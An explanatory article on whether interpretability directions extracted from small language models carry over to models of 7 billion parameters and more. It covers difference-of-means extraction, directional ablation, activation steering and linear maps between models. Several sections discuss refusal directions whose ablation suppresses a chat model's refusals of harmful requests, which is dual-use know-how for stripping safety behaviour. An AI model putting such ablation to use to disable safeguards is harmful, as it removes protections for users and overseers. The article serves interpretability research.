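# Do directions found in small language models hold in models of 7 billion parameters and more?

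## What an ablation study measures and what "transfer" can mean

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Interpretability researchers study how it computes those probabilities. They often find a direction in the model's internal activations that seems to represent a concept, remove it, and measure how the output changes. If a model can no longer distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones after a direction is removed, it was probably using that direction to do so.

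Ablation experiments are much easier to run on small models, but researchers often want conclusions about larger ones. The small model they study is the proxy model, and the larger one they want to draw conclusions about is the target model. Here, the proxies have between 124 million and 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the targets have 7 billion or more. Whether a result from the proxy holds in the target is several questions, which are easier to tell apart once the experiment is clear.

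### From two sets of prompts to a direction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share one design. Most work on directions assumes the account of transformers given in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token has a vector, a list of numbers, that runs through the whole network. Each layer computes an output from this vector and adds it to the vector. The output comes partly from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and partly from a feedforward network, which works on one token at a time. The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into next-token probabilities. The model's width is the number of entries in the vector, and its depth is the number of layers.

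A direction is a vector of length one with the same dimension as the residual stream. Researchers usually compute one as a difference of means. They run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, average the residual stream over each set at a chosen layer and token, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length one. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) did this with made-up film reviews that differed only in an adjective and a verb, both positive or both negative, and also tried four other methods. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 124-million-parameter model from 2019, the difference of means had a cosine similarity of at least 0.83 with the direction from each other method (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). So little was lost by using the simplest method, at least for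 sentiment in that model.

Suppose the vectors have three entries and average (4, 5, 1) over the positive reviews and (1, 1, 1) over the negative ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

### Taking the direction out

Directional ablation removes from an activation h whatever part of it lies along v:

h' = h − (h·v)v

If v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 1, 3), then h·v = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2. Subtracting 2v = (1.2, 1.6, 0) from h gives h' = (0.8, −0.6, 3), and h'·v is zero. The third entry is still 3 because its axis is at right angles to v, and ablation removes only the component along v.

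This makes ablation a narrow intervention, but not necessarily a neutral one. In the toy example, the average component along v is 6.4 for positive reviews and 1.4 for negative reviews, so setting it to zero puts an activation below even the average negative review. The other common choice, replacing the component with its average over some dataset, avoids this. Subtracting the component at only one layer may have little effect, since later layers can write it back, so the experiment usually repeats the subtraction at every layer and every token.

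Activation addition, the companion experiment, tests whether the direction is enough to bring about a behaviour, whereas ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction. It adds a multiple of the direction, h' = h + αv, to push the model towards the concept. With α = 5, the same h becomes (5, 5, 3), and its component along v rises from 2 to 7. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) builds the added vector from as few as two contrasting prompts, for example one about love and one about hate.

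An ablation study has to report at least two quantities: how much ablating the direction changes the behaviour under study, and how much ablating control directions changes it. The controls are needed because any ablation disturbs a model somewhat, and they separate the loss of the feature from general damage. For one of their tests, Tigges and colleagues used Pythia-2.8B, an open model just above the proxy range, and picked real film reviews that it classified correctly, so accuracy began at 100%. When they ablated a sentiment direction found by optimisation at every token and layer, accuracy fell to 62%, where guessing would give about 50%. Ablating random directions as controls changed the results by less than 1%.

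The other quantity concerns everything that was supposed to stay the same. Run the original model and the ablated one on prompts that have nothing to do with the behaviour, and compare their next-token probabilities, P for the original and Q for the ablated model. The KL divergence between them is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · ln( P(t) / Q(t) )

where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary and the natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. If the original model gives three possible tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the ablated model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the terms are 0.108, −0.081 and 0, and the divergence is 0.027 nats. Identical predictions give zero, and there is no upper limit. Values from different studies are hard to compare, for one thing because, as *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) points out,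 the measured figure depends on the texts.

### Where the method comes from

The version above, which takes a difference of means and removes it at every layer and token, comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). Tigges and colleagues had ablated sentiment directions the year before, and researchers had been erasing concepts from representations by linear projection for some years before that. Arditi and colleagues added breadth by finding, in each of 13 chat models from five families, one direction whose removal sharply lowered the rate at which the model refused harmful requests and whose addition made it refuse harmless ones.

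Two of the 13 models, Qwen 1.8B and Gemma 2B, fall in the proxy range. Five have 6 to 8 billion parameters, two have 13 or 14 billion, one has 34 billion and three have 70 or 72 billion. That is a good range for a method paper, but the researchers extracted a fresh direction in every model and never moved a vector from one model to another. They also accepted only candidate directions whose removal kept the KL divergence on harmless prompts below 0.1 nats, so the small side effects are partly a product of the selection. The result shows that each of these models contains at least one direction that works and does little other damage by that measure, but not how often a difference of means would do the same without this filter. Arditi and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold in untested models, especially larger ones.

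### How small is small

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 12 | 768 |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 32 | 2,560 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 28 | 3,584 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 32 | 4,096 |

Width rises steadily down this table, but depth does not. Microsoft's Phi-2 has more layers than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B but well under half as many parameters. Even within one family, a smaller model can have more layers. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 36 layers for the 3-billion-parameter model and 28 for the 7-billion one. Because "layer 14" can fall at a different relative depth in each model, researchers usually give a layer's position as a fraction of the model's total depth.

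A direction from GPT-2 small has 768 entries and an activation in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584, as *Reviser* (2026) records in its list of model configurations, so the product h·v is undefined. Even if the widths were equal, there would be no reason to expect the twelfth entry, say, to represent the same thing in two separately trained models. A researcher must therefore fit a map from one model's activations to the other's before moving a vector between them.

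The most obvious reason to use small models as proxies is memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, GPT-2 small takes up a quarter of a gigabyte, a 7-billion-parameter model about 14 gigabytes and a 72-billion-parameter model about 144. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) worked with 11 models of 1 to 72 billion parameters on two 48-gigabyte graphics cards. They compressed the weights of the two largest to four bits because neither model would have fitted at two bytes per parameter.

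Ablation also takes many runs. A difference of means exists at every layer and every token position, so an 80-layer model with five plausible positions has 400 candidate directions, each of which needs its own ablated run over a set of test prompts. Doing this once is feasible even for a big model. Arditi and colleagues report that it took about an hour for their 72-billion-parameter model. Repeating it with new prompts, other concepts and more controls takes far more compute. Armstrong and colleagues repeated their main experiments with five random draws of the prompts, but ran ablation with only one. Studies with less compute have to cut back further. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), which covers models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, cites hardware as the limit on its model sizes, layers and trials. Its end-to-end causal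 test had 30 trials per pair of models, and the single positive result has a confidence interval from 10% to 40%.

A proxy can also be too small, because an ablation can only remove a behaviour that the model shows. Tigges and colleagues studied one task in Pythia-2.8B because it was the smallest model that could do it. The task used short stories about two characters with opposite feelings about parties.

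The meaning of "large", like that of "small", varies between papers. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), a study of how training data shapes models of different sizes, the large reference model had 760 million parameters, the most that an academic budget could cover. By the standards of 2026, even a 7-billion-parameter model is small. *VERS* (2026) takes a direction that affects how long a reasoning model deliberates and maps it from a Qwen3 model of 1.7 billion parameters into models of 8, 30 and 235 billion. The evidence is therefore best divided into three bands by model size: 7 to 9 billion parameters, 27 to 72 billion, and anything larger. Most "large" models in this literature are in the lower two.

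### Three claims inside one word

Saying that a direction "transfers" from a small model (the proxy) to a large one (the target) can mean three things. It can mean that the proxy's vector works in the target after researchers send it through a map fitted between the two models. This is a carried direction, while a native direction is one extracted from the target itself. It can also mean that rerunning the same recipe in the target, with the same prompts, layer choice and arithmetic, produces a working direction. Or it can mean that the finding holds, so if one direction was enough to remove a behaviour in the proxy with small side effects, one will also be enough in the target, with similarly small side effects.

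These are separate claims, not stronger and weaker versions of one claim. In some cases in the experiments of Armstrong and colleagues, one holds and another does not.

A carried vector can fail in a model where the recipe works. When the researchers fitted their maps only on grade-school maths problems, carried refusal directions had about 2% of the effect that native directions had in the same targets (this share is called the recovery). The native directions worked, so the fault lay in the map. The recipe can also fail where a carried vector works. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a native sentiment probe, which classifies reviews by their component along a direction, was right only 67% of the time, and probes carried in from other models did better. The model therefore had a usable sentiment direction, even though the recipe gave a poor result. Because Qwen2.5-1.5B is a small model, this example shows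 that such a failure is possible but isn't evidence about larger models.

A direction can exist in a large model even if the method used to add it in other models fails there. Armstrong and colleagues had decided in advance to add refusal directions halfway through each network. That depth worked in every other model with a usable native direction. In Qwen2.5-72B, the native direction had no effect at half depth, at any strength they tried, but had its full effect at three-quarters depth. A researcher who had chosen the depth using small models and tested no other would have concluded that the 72B model has no such direction.

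Gemma-2-27B is the most awkward case. Native and carried directions both worked there when added to the activations, and the carried ones recovered at least 97% of the native effect when the map was built from suitable prompts. Removing the native direction also changed the targeted behaviour, but it made every response repetitive. So the vector and the recipe transferred, but the finding that one can remove the direction with little other damage did not. Arditi and colleagues saw no such damage in the older Gemma 7B, whose score on a test of general knowledge barely changed (51.8 against 51.7). The two models differ in generation as well as size, so size may not be the cause. Armstrong and colleagues left Gemma-2-27B out of their ablation averages under a rule added after the main run, and they report that including it changes none of their conclusions. The exclusion is reasonable for a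 paper about carrying vectors, but the model is among the most informative in the set for judging whether a small-model finding holds at 27 billion parameters.

Each of the three claims can be about detecting a concept or about removing it. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reruns one recipe for detection in Qwen3.5 models of 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. The AUROC (the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one) is 0.98 to 0.99 in all three. This is good evidence that the recipe transfers for detection up to 9 billion parameters, but it involves no ablation and so doesn't test removal.

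*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) ablated directions for 17 concepts across 29 base models (models without chat training). Removing a concept's direction cut the separation between the two classes of prompts by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. Separation is a distance between activations inside the model, so a large drop in it may not change what the model writes. The paper is an independent preprint whose second version withdraws several claims from the first, so its figures deserve some caution. It reports that the ablation overshot in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. Henry attributes this exception to the GPT-2 family rather than the number of layers, because GPT-2 medium has twice as many layers as GPT-2 small. A result from GPT-2 small may therefore be specific to that family, which matters when choosing a small model as a proxy.

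## How model size changes the direction that is extracted

Researchers can compute a difference of means for any two sets of prompts in any model. For example, they can run harmful and harmless requests through GPT-2 small and subtract one average activation from the other to get a vector of 768 numbers, even though nobody trained GPT-2 to refuse anything. That vector probably represents the topics of the requests. Extracting a direction from a small model therefore doesn't show that the model has the behaviour, and the direction can be a bad guide to the corresponding direction in a larger model even before anyone transfers it between models or removes it.

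### Behaviours the small model lacks

Refusal comes mostly from chat training, in which developers further train a base model to answer requests and decline some of them. GPT-2 and Pythia never had this training. The chat version of Llama-3.1-8B has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, but the two also differ in model family, training data and kind of training. If a refusal direction works only in the Llama model, size may not be the reason.

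Chat training doesn't guarantee refusal either. Armstrong and colleagues found that the chat version of Mistral-7B refused only 9% of harmful prompts, and that adding its own refusal direction made it refuse 20% of harmless ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B, with about a fifth of the parameters, refused 91% of harmful prompts. The researchers excluded Mistral-7B as a target for refusal because they required a model to refuse at least half of the harmful prompts unaided, and its own direction to raise refusal of harmless prompts by at least 30 points. Without such a check, researchers comparing model sizes can conclude that a direction is missing when the model actually lacks the behaviour.

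For factual knowledge, size itself seems to matter more. Armstrong and colleagues also extracted a "correctness direction" from each model. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average activation on the wrong answers from the activation on the right one, and averaged these differences. On new questions, they picked the candidate answer whose activation had the largest component along the direction. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which has questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. The table gives the results in per cent. Each arrow runs from a model's ordinary accuracy to its accuracy with its own correctness direction, and the last column gives the accuracy of its own sentiment direction.

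| Model | Harmful prompts refused | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 73 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 73 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 91 | 45 → 49 | 29 → 66 | 67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 94 | 52 → 65 | 39 → 72 | 94 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 94 | 52 → 77 | 36 → 73 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89 | 52 → 78 | 40 → 71 | 94 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 | 57 → 69 | 39 → 74 | 91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86 | 53 → 69 | 34 → 78 | 90 |
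| Gemma-2-9B | 95 | 64 → 85 | 43 → 82 | 95 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 89 | 64 → 89 | 47 → 85 | 96 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89 | 58 → 82 | 41 → 81 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64 | 58 → 93 | 45 → 84 | 93 |

On ARC-Challenge, the direction fails in the two smallest models. It makes Llama-3.2-1B slightly worse, and it improves Qwen2.5-1.5B by four points, less than the five the researchers required. Every model from Gemma-2-2B upwards gains at least 12 points, and the largest model gains the most. However, Phi-3-mini gains 25 points and Llama-3.1-8B, with twice as many parameters, gains only 16, so the gain does not rise steadily with size.

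Low accuracy alone doesn't explain the failures. Without help, Llama-3.2-1B does even worse on TruthfulQA than on ARC-Challenge, but its own direction raises its TruthfulQA accuracy by 43 points, nearly the largest gain of all 11 models. Perhaps even a small model has seen popular misconceptions described as false, or can recognize them by their wording, whereas picking out a wrong fact in a science question takes knowledge that it lacks. Whether a 1-billion-parameter model has a correctness direction therefore depends on the benchmark. For sentiment, size hardly matters within the Llama family, where the models of 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters score 92%, 90% and 92%.

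An older experiment also found that the effect of model size depends on the concept. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, took pairs of sentences that differed only in "his" or "her" and swapped their components along a direction. If the direction carries gender, the model's predictions should follow the swapped component. The gender directions that Fabien found by optimisation worked about equally well in the 48-layer GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and in GPT-J, with 6 billion. A direction for whether a prompt was full of true or false facts worked less well in the smaller model. The experiment compared only two models. Fabien also became less enthusiastic about the search method later, partly because it did much worse on ordinary web text in which a program had swapped the pronouns and names.

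The Pythia models allow a cleaner comparison because they were all trained on the same data in the same order. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025) compares the versions with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. For each everyday concept, such as "cat", the study identifies "expert neurons", whose individual activity separates sentences containing the concept from other sentences. It then tests whether concepts that people judge to be similar share more expert neurons. Over 1,000 word pairs, the correlation between neuron overlap and human similarity judgments was 0.70 in the smallest model, 0.77 in the middle one and 0.79 in the largest, compared with 0.84 for agreement between people. So for common nouns, a 1-billion-parameter proxy represents the similarities between concepts in nearly the same way as a 12-billion-parameter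 target. The gap between model sizes widened under a stricter threshold for expert neurons, because the smaller models have fewer neurons that pass it. This evidence is indirect, since sets of neurons are not directions in the residual stream.

Even within one family, researchers have to compare models at the same point in training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* follows OLMo models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion. In both families, the effective number of dimensions of the representations first collapses, then expands, and then shrinks again. Two checkpoints of different sizes could therefore differ because they are at different stages of training.

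### Sampling noise in wider models

Even if both models have the concept, the extracted direction is only an estimate because it comes from a sample of prompts. Its error can grow with the model's width.

Let δ be the true difference between the two class means. Assume each activation is its class mean plus independent noise with variance σ² in each of the d entries (isotropic noise, meaning equal in every direction). Averaging over n prompts per class divides the variance by n. Subtracting the two averages adds their variances, so each entry of the estimated difference has error variance 2σ²/n. Summed over all d entries, the squared length of the error is about 2σ²d/n.

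In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random error is almost at right angles to δ. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the estimate is then about ‖δ‖² + 2σ²d/n. The cosine similarity between the estimate and the true direction is ‖δ‖ divided by the length of the estimate, which gives

cos ≈ 1 / √(1 + 2σ²d / (n‖δ‖²))

If a researcher uses 128 prompts per class, the number that Armstrong and colleagues used for refusal, and the class means lie four standard deviations apart (‖δ‖ = 4σ), the fraction under the root becomes d/1024. At this separation, a threshold halfway between the means along the true direction would classify about 98% of prompts correctly. The cosine is about 0.76 at the width of GPT-2 small (768) and about 0.45 at the width of Llama-3.1-8B (4,096). Reaching 0.76 in the wider model would take about 683 prompts per class.

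Because of this error, ablating the estimated direction removes only part of the component along the true one. The share removed is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 57% at width 768 and 20% at width 4,096. An ablation could therefore work in the small model and fail in the large one only because too few prompts were used, even if the concept is equally linear in both.

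Directions extracted from real activations are less noisy than the formula predicts. With 16 prompts per class, the formula gives a cosine of 0.17 at width 4,096. But when Armstrong and colleagues rebuilt refusal directions in real models from 16 prompts per class, the rebuilt directions kept 97% of the effect of the full ones. Their experiment measured behaviour rather than cosines, but a direction that was almost entirely noise would be unlikely to do so well.

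The weakest part of the derivation is its assumption that every entry has equal noise. If the noise is unequal, the total variance T replaces σ²d in the formula, and extra entries that barely vary add almost nothing to T. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, sorted the directions of the last layer's activations by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them. The unembedding is the final matrix, which turns the activation into a score for each token. In the Pythia, Llama and Qwen models that Xu tested, the most and the least amplified directions held more than their share of the variance.

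How researchers process the data also changes the result. Armstrong and colleagues rescale every activation to length one before averaging, so T can't exceed 1 at any width. Matched prompts, such as the film reviews used by Tigges and colleagues, reduce the noise, because much of it is common to both classes and cancels in the subtraction. ‖δ‖ may also grow with width. If a wider model spreads a concept over proportionally more entries, ‖δ‖² grows in proportion to d, and the width cancels out of the formula.

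Noise remains a problem for subtler concepts. Armstrong and colleagues found that correctness directions built from 10 labelled questions kept 70% of the gain on ARC-Challenge that they got with 50. Sentiment directions built from 10 labelled reviews were about 13 points less accurate than those built from 100. These figures are averages over models, so we can't tell from them whether wider models need more prompts.

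Researchers can check for sampling noise in a model by extracting the direction twice, from separate sets of prompts. Under the same assumptions, the cosine between the two estimates is about the square of each one's cosine with the true direction. In the example above, the cosine between the estimates would be 0.57 in the narrow model and 0.20 in the wide one. The check detects only sampling noise, so two estimates can match perfectly and still represent the wrong concept.

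The cosine also does not fully measure how much harm an error causes. Xu changed the final activation along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. In all ten models, from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, these changes shifted the predictions several times as much on average as random changes of the same length. Two estimates with the same cosine can therefore have quite different side effects, at least at the last layer, the only one Xu tested.

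### The layer where the direction works

Most researchers extract a direction at one layer, and a layer that works well in the proxy may work badly in the target. Before their main experiments, Armstrong and colleagues added each model's own refusal direction at three relative depths. The table groups the models by family. For each model, it lists the number of layers and the highest percentage of harmless prompts refused at each depth across five steering strengths.

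| Model | Layers | Quarter depth | Half depth | Three-quarters depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 56 | 100 | 98 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 46 | 100 | 100 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 2 | 50 | 31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 38 | 88 | 41 |
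| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 32 | 58 | 94 | 97 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 5 | 20 | 6 |

The effect of model size on the depth at which the direction works varies by family, though half depth is a sensible default. In Gemma 2, the direction works earlier in larger models, and refusal at quarter depth rises with size from 5% to 56% to 100%. In Qwen2.5, it works later in the largest model, which has 72 billion parameters and responds fully only at three-quarters depth, while the two smaller models do so at half depth. The Llama models follow neither pattern. The 8-billion-parameter model responds fully at quarter depth and hardly at all at three-quarters, while the smaller and larger models respond most at half depth. The number of layers doesn't explain the Qwen2.5-72B result, since Llama-3.1-70B also has 80 layers and responds at half depth.

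The table covers only three depths, which are 20 layers apart in an 80-layer model, so the best layer could lie anywhere between them. But it still shows that the best relative depth in a small model can't be reused in the target model without a new search.

The strength also has to be set again for each model size. Armstrong and colleagues expressed it as a multiple of the typical length of a model's activations, and looked for the smallest of five values at which a model refused at least half of the harmless prompts. This value rose with size in Qwen2.5, from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.8. In Gemma 2 it was 0.4 in the two smaller models and 0.1 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

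A direction can also change between layers of the same model. Fabien found that the gender direction changed gradually through the network. Results posted under the article for a suite of models of different sizes showed no clear overall trend, but in some larger models the direction that affected the output changed radically from one region of layers to the next. A single vector from the middle of such a model would match its later layers poorly.

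Late layers may need particular care in narrow models. The first version of Xu's preprint, from May 2026, had a different main claim and a different title, *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*. In it, Xu tested whether the distances between a layer's activations line up with the directions that the unembedding uses. Pythia models with a width of 1,024 or less gradually lost this alignment in their late layers during training, even as their predictions kept improving, while models with a width of 2,048 or more kept it. In the narrow models, a few dominant directions had moved away from those the unembedding uses, and removing them restored the alignment.

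If this is right, the dividing line in Pythia falls between 410 million and 1 billion parameters, which is within the range of proxy sizes. GPT-2 small would then be below the line, while a 2.7-billion-parameter proxy would be above it, along with any 7-billion-parameter target. The claim no longer appears in the abstract of the November revision, so it is better treated as a reason to distrust late layers in very narrow proxies than as an established threshold.

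Another measure of how representations develop over the layers shows no steady trend with model size. In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) trained a classifier at every layer to read linguistic properties from the activations. The index measures how abruptly the classifiers' accuracy rises from one layer to the next. Rahbar had predicted that larger models would have a higher index. In Pythia, it rose from 60 at 70 million parameters to 173 at 410 million and 176 at 1.4 billion, then fell to 158 at 6.9 billion. In GPT-2, it also peaked in a middle-sized model.

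The fall in the index among the largest models probably doesn't need explaining. The confidence intervals for the two largest Pythia models overlap, running from 76 to 254 and from 95 to 225, and 23% of all the fitted curves hit the maximum value that Rahbar allowed. By the paper's formula, an index of 100 also means that the rise takes about 0.04 of a layer, which a classifier at every whole layer can't distinguish from any other sudden jump. The lower value for the 70-million-parameter model is more believable, because its interval doesn't overlap with the next larger model's.

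*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures a different property, which is how closely the distances between a prompt's tokens resemble distances on a tree. Parameter count alone is a weak predictor of this resemblance. Most of the visible difference between sizes appears in the first few layers and near the end, with a plateau between them. On this measure at least, small and large models are most alike in the middle layers, where researchers often extract directions.

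### One direction or several

A difference of means gives exactly one vector. If a model represents a behaviour with several directions, that vector captures only part of the behaviour. The number of directions could depend on model size.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tried to count them. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions with which a researcher can reliably both induce and suppress it, and beyond which further directions add little. They took the activation differences from 200 contrasting pairs and extracted one, two, three or five directions from them. To ablate several directions at right angles to each other, one subtracts the component along each:

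h' = h − (h·v₁)v₁ − … − (h·vₖ)vₖ

With k = 1, this is ordinary directional ablation. An attempt counted as a success only if the response was still coherent.

In both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, ablating one direction was enough to suppress refusals of harmful requests that came from safety training. Ablating five directions was not enough in either model when an instruction told it to refuse every request, even a question about nuclear fusion. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablation had little effect on these instructed refusals, whereas in Qwen2.5-3B it changed them but made many responses incoherent. Ablating the directions for safety refusal also did little to suppress instructed refusals.

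For safety refusal, this result agrees with Arditi and colleagues, who found that one selected direction was enough in 13 models from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The comparison does not test the effect of size, because the two models belong to different families and the smaller one is already just above the proxy range. It does suggest that the kind of behaviour matters more than the number of parameters, because the two models gave the same result for each kind of refusal, while the result differed between the kinds.

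The method of extraction mattered more in the larger model. Wang and colleagues used three methods. K-means groups the differences into clusters and takes the centre of each, so with one cluster it gives the difference of means. Singular value decomposition finds the directions along which the differences are largest. Principal component analysis does the same after subtracting the average difference, which is what a difference of means keeps. All three methods gave effective directions for safety refusal in Qwen2.5-3B, but principal component analysis did not in Llama-3.1-8B. The close agreement between methods that Tigges and colleagues found for sentiment in GPT-2 small therefore may not hold in a larger model or for another concept.

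Weak evidence suggests a difference within the Llama family. *Refusal Structure Across Models*, a personal replication on a web page, reports that one direction was mostly enough in Llama-3.1-8B but not in Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, although it was enough in three Qwen and Gemma models of about 2 billion parameters. Consistent with this, Armstrong and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B refused only about half of the harmless prompts at the best depth and strength they tried, while Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B refused all of them. If the Llama pattern is real, the smaller model has the more complicated structure, and a researcher who used it as a proxy would wrongly expect the same of the larger one.

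The number of directions a researcher finds also depends on how broadly they define the behaviour. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) divides refusals into 11 categories and extracts a direction for each. The directions differ, and those for safety and content policy are closer to each other than to those for requests that are too vague or that a model can't carry out. After ablation, several components of refusal remain. One study could therefore report a single direction in a small model, and another could report several in a large model only because it used a wider range of prompts.

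## How a direction is carried from a small model into a large one

A researcher can't add a direction from GPT-2 small to an activation in Llama-3.1-8B, because the direction has 768 numbers and the activation has 4,096. Equal widths would not help, because the coordinates each model uses are close to arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can rotate a transformer's residual stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing the model's predictions.

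The small model and the large one can process the same text, so each prompt gives a pair of activations, one from each model. Researchers can use many such pairs to fit a map between the two models' activations.

### Fitting the map

Armstrong and colleagues take the activation at the last token of each prompt and scale it to length one. They then fit a linear map with an intercept:

y ≈ xW + b

For this pair of models, x would be a row of 768 numbers from GPT-2 small and y a row of 4,096 from Llama-3.1-8B. W is a 768 × 4,096 matrix with about 3.1 million numbers, and b is the intercept. Researchers use only the last token, so they don't have to match tokens between model families that split text differently.

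Armstrong and colleagues fit the maps with ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared entries of W. The penalty is needed because there are few prompts. One of their maps from Gemma-2-2B, which has a width of 2,304, is fit on only 512 prompts, and without a penalty infinitely many maps would match those prompts perfectly. They choose the λ that gives the lowest error when each prompt is predicted from all the others.

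The prompts used to fit the map need no labels. For sentiment, they can include film reviews, but the regression doesn't use whether each review is positive. Only extracting the direction from the small model requires labelled examples.

### Which layers to connect

Each map connects one layer of the small model to one layer of the large one, usually at the same relative depth. Half depth is layer 6 of 12 in GPT-2 small and layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

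*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) fixes a layer in the small model and picks the large-model layer whose activations correlate best with those of the small model's layer after linear transformations of both. For layer 6 of GPT-2 small, this gave layer 10 of the 24 in GPT-2 medium, a little before the halfway point.

Researchers have paired different layers even for the same two models. Chen and colleagues connected layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B to layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B, at 77% and 79% of the models' respective depths. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, connected the same small-model layer to layer 20 of the larger model, at 48% of its depth, although they recommend pairing layers at similar relative depths. In both studies, some carried vectors steered the larger model, so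 the exact pairing may matter less than finding a layer in the larger model where steering works at all.

Early layers are the easiest to map from one model to another. When Armstrong and colleagues fitted maps on nine kinds of text, the maps predicted 62% of the variance in the target model's activations at quarter depth, 47% at half depth and 34% at the last layer. However, several of their models hardly responded to steering at quarter depth, so the layer with the most accurate map can be a poor place to steer.

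### Steering directions and probes need different maps

Let δ be the difference of means in the small model, x̄₊ − x̄₋. The map sends the two class means to x̄₊W + b and x̄₋W + b, and subtracting one from the other gives

(x̄₊W + b) − (x̄₋W + b) = δW

The intercept cancels. It also cancels in steering, because adding δ to a small-model activation moves the predicted large-model activation by δW, whatever the original activation was.

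Chen and colleagues therefore leave out the intercept, b, when they carry a vector. Bello and colleagues include it, so their carried vector is δW + b. This adds the same b to every direction, whatever the concept, and the carried versions of δ and −δ are no longer opposites. Their vectors still steered the larger model, perhaps because b was small compared with δW, but it may not be for another pair of models.

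A probe has to be carried differently because it reads activations instead of changing them. In the small model, it computes a score x·w. In the large model only y is available, so the researcher fits a second regression in the reverse direction, x ≈ yV + a, and substitutes it:

x·w ≈ (yV + a)·w = y·(wVᵀ) + a·w

The constant a·w shifts every score equally, so it doesn't change their order. The carried probe is therefore wVᵀ, where Vᵀ is the transpose of the reverse map. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, call these two rules the steering law and the probe law.

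The steering law and the probe law can give very different directions. Suppose both models have two-entry activations, and the target's are the same as the small model's except that the first entry is ten times as big. The steering law turns (0.6, 0.8) into (6, 0.8), and the probe law turns it into (0.06, 0.8). These directions are 78° apart. Steering has to add ten times as much to the first entry, while a probe has to give that entry a tenth of the weight to compute the same score. The two laws agree for every direction only if the map is a rotation, possibly with uniform scaling. When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering law to carry probes into Gemma-3-12B, the carried probes achieved at most 17% of the above-chance performance of the target's own probes.

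Ablation uses its direction v twice, first to measure the component h·v and then to subtract that multiple of v. Armstrong and colleagues use the vector from the steering law for both steps. This makes sense for imitating ablation with a native direction, which also uses one difference of means for both steps. An exact copy of the small model's ablation would instead measure the component with vVᵀ and subtract along vW.

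The last step is to scale the carried vector to length one and set its strength relative to the target's own activations. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker used, the typical length of an activation was about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B, so a vector that is large in one model can be negligible in another. Armstrong and colleagues chose each target's strength by testing the direction found in that target itself, and chose the depth in Qwen2.5-72B the same way. Setting up their interventions therefore used labels from the target, although fitting their maps did not.

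### The claim that a linear map exists

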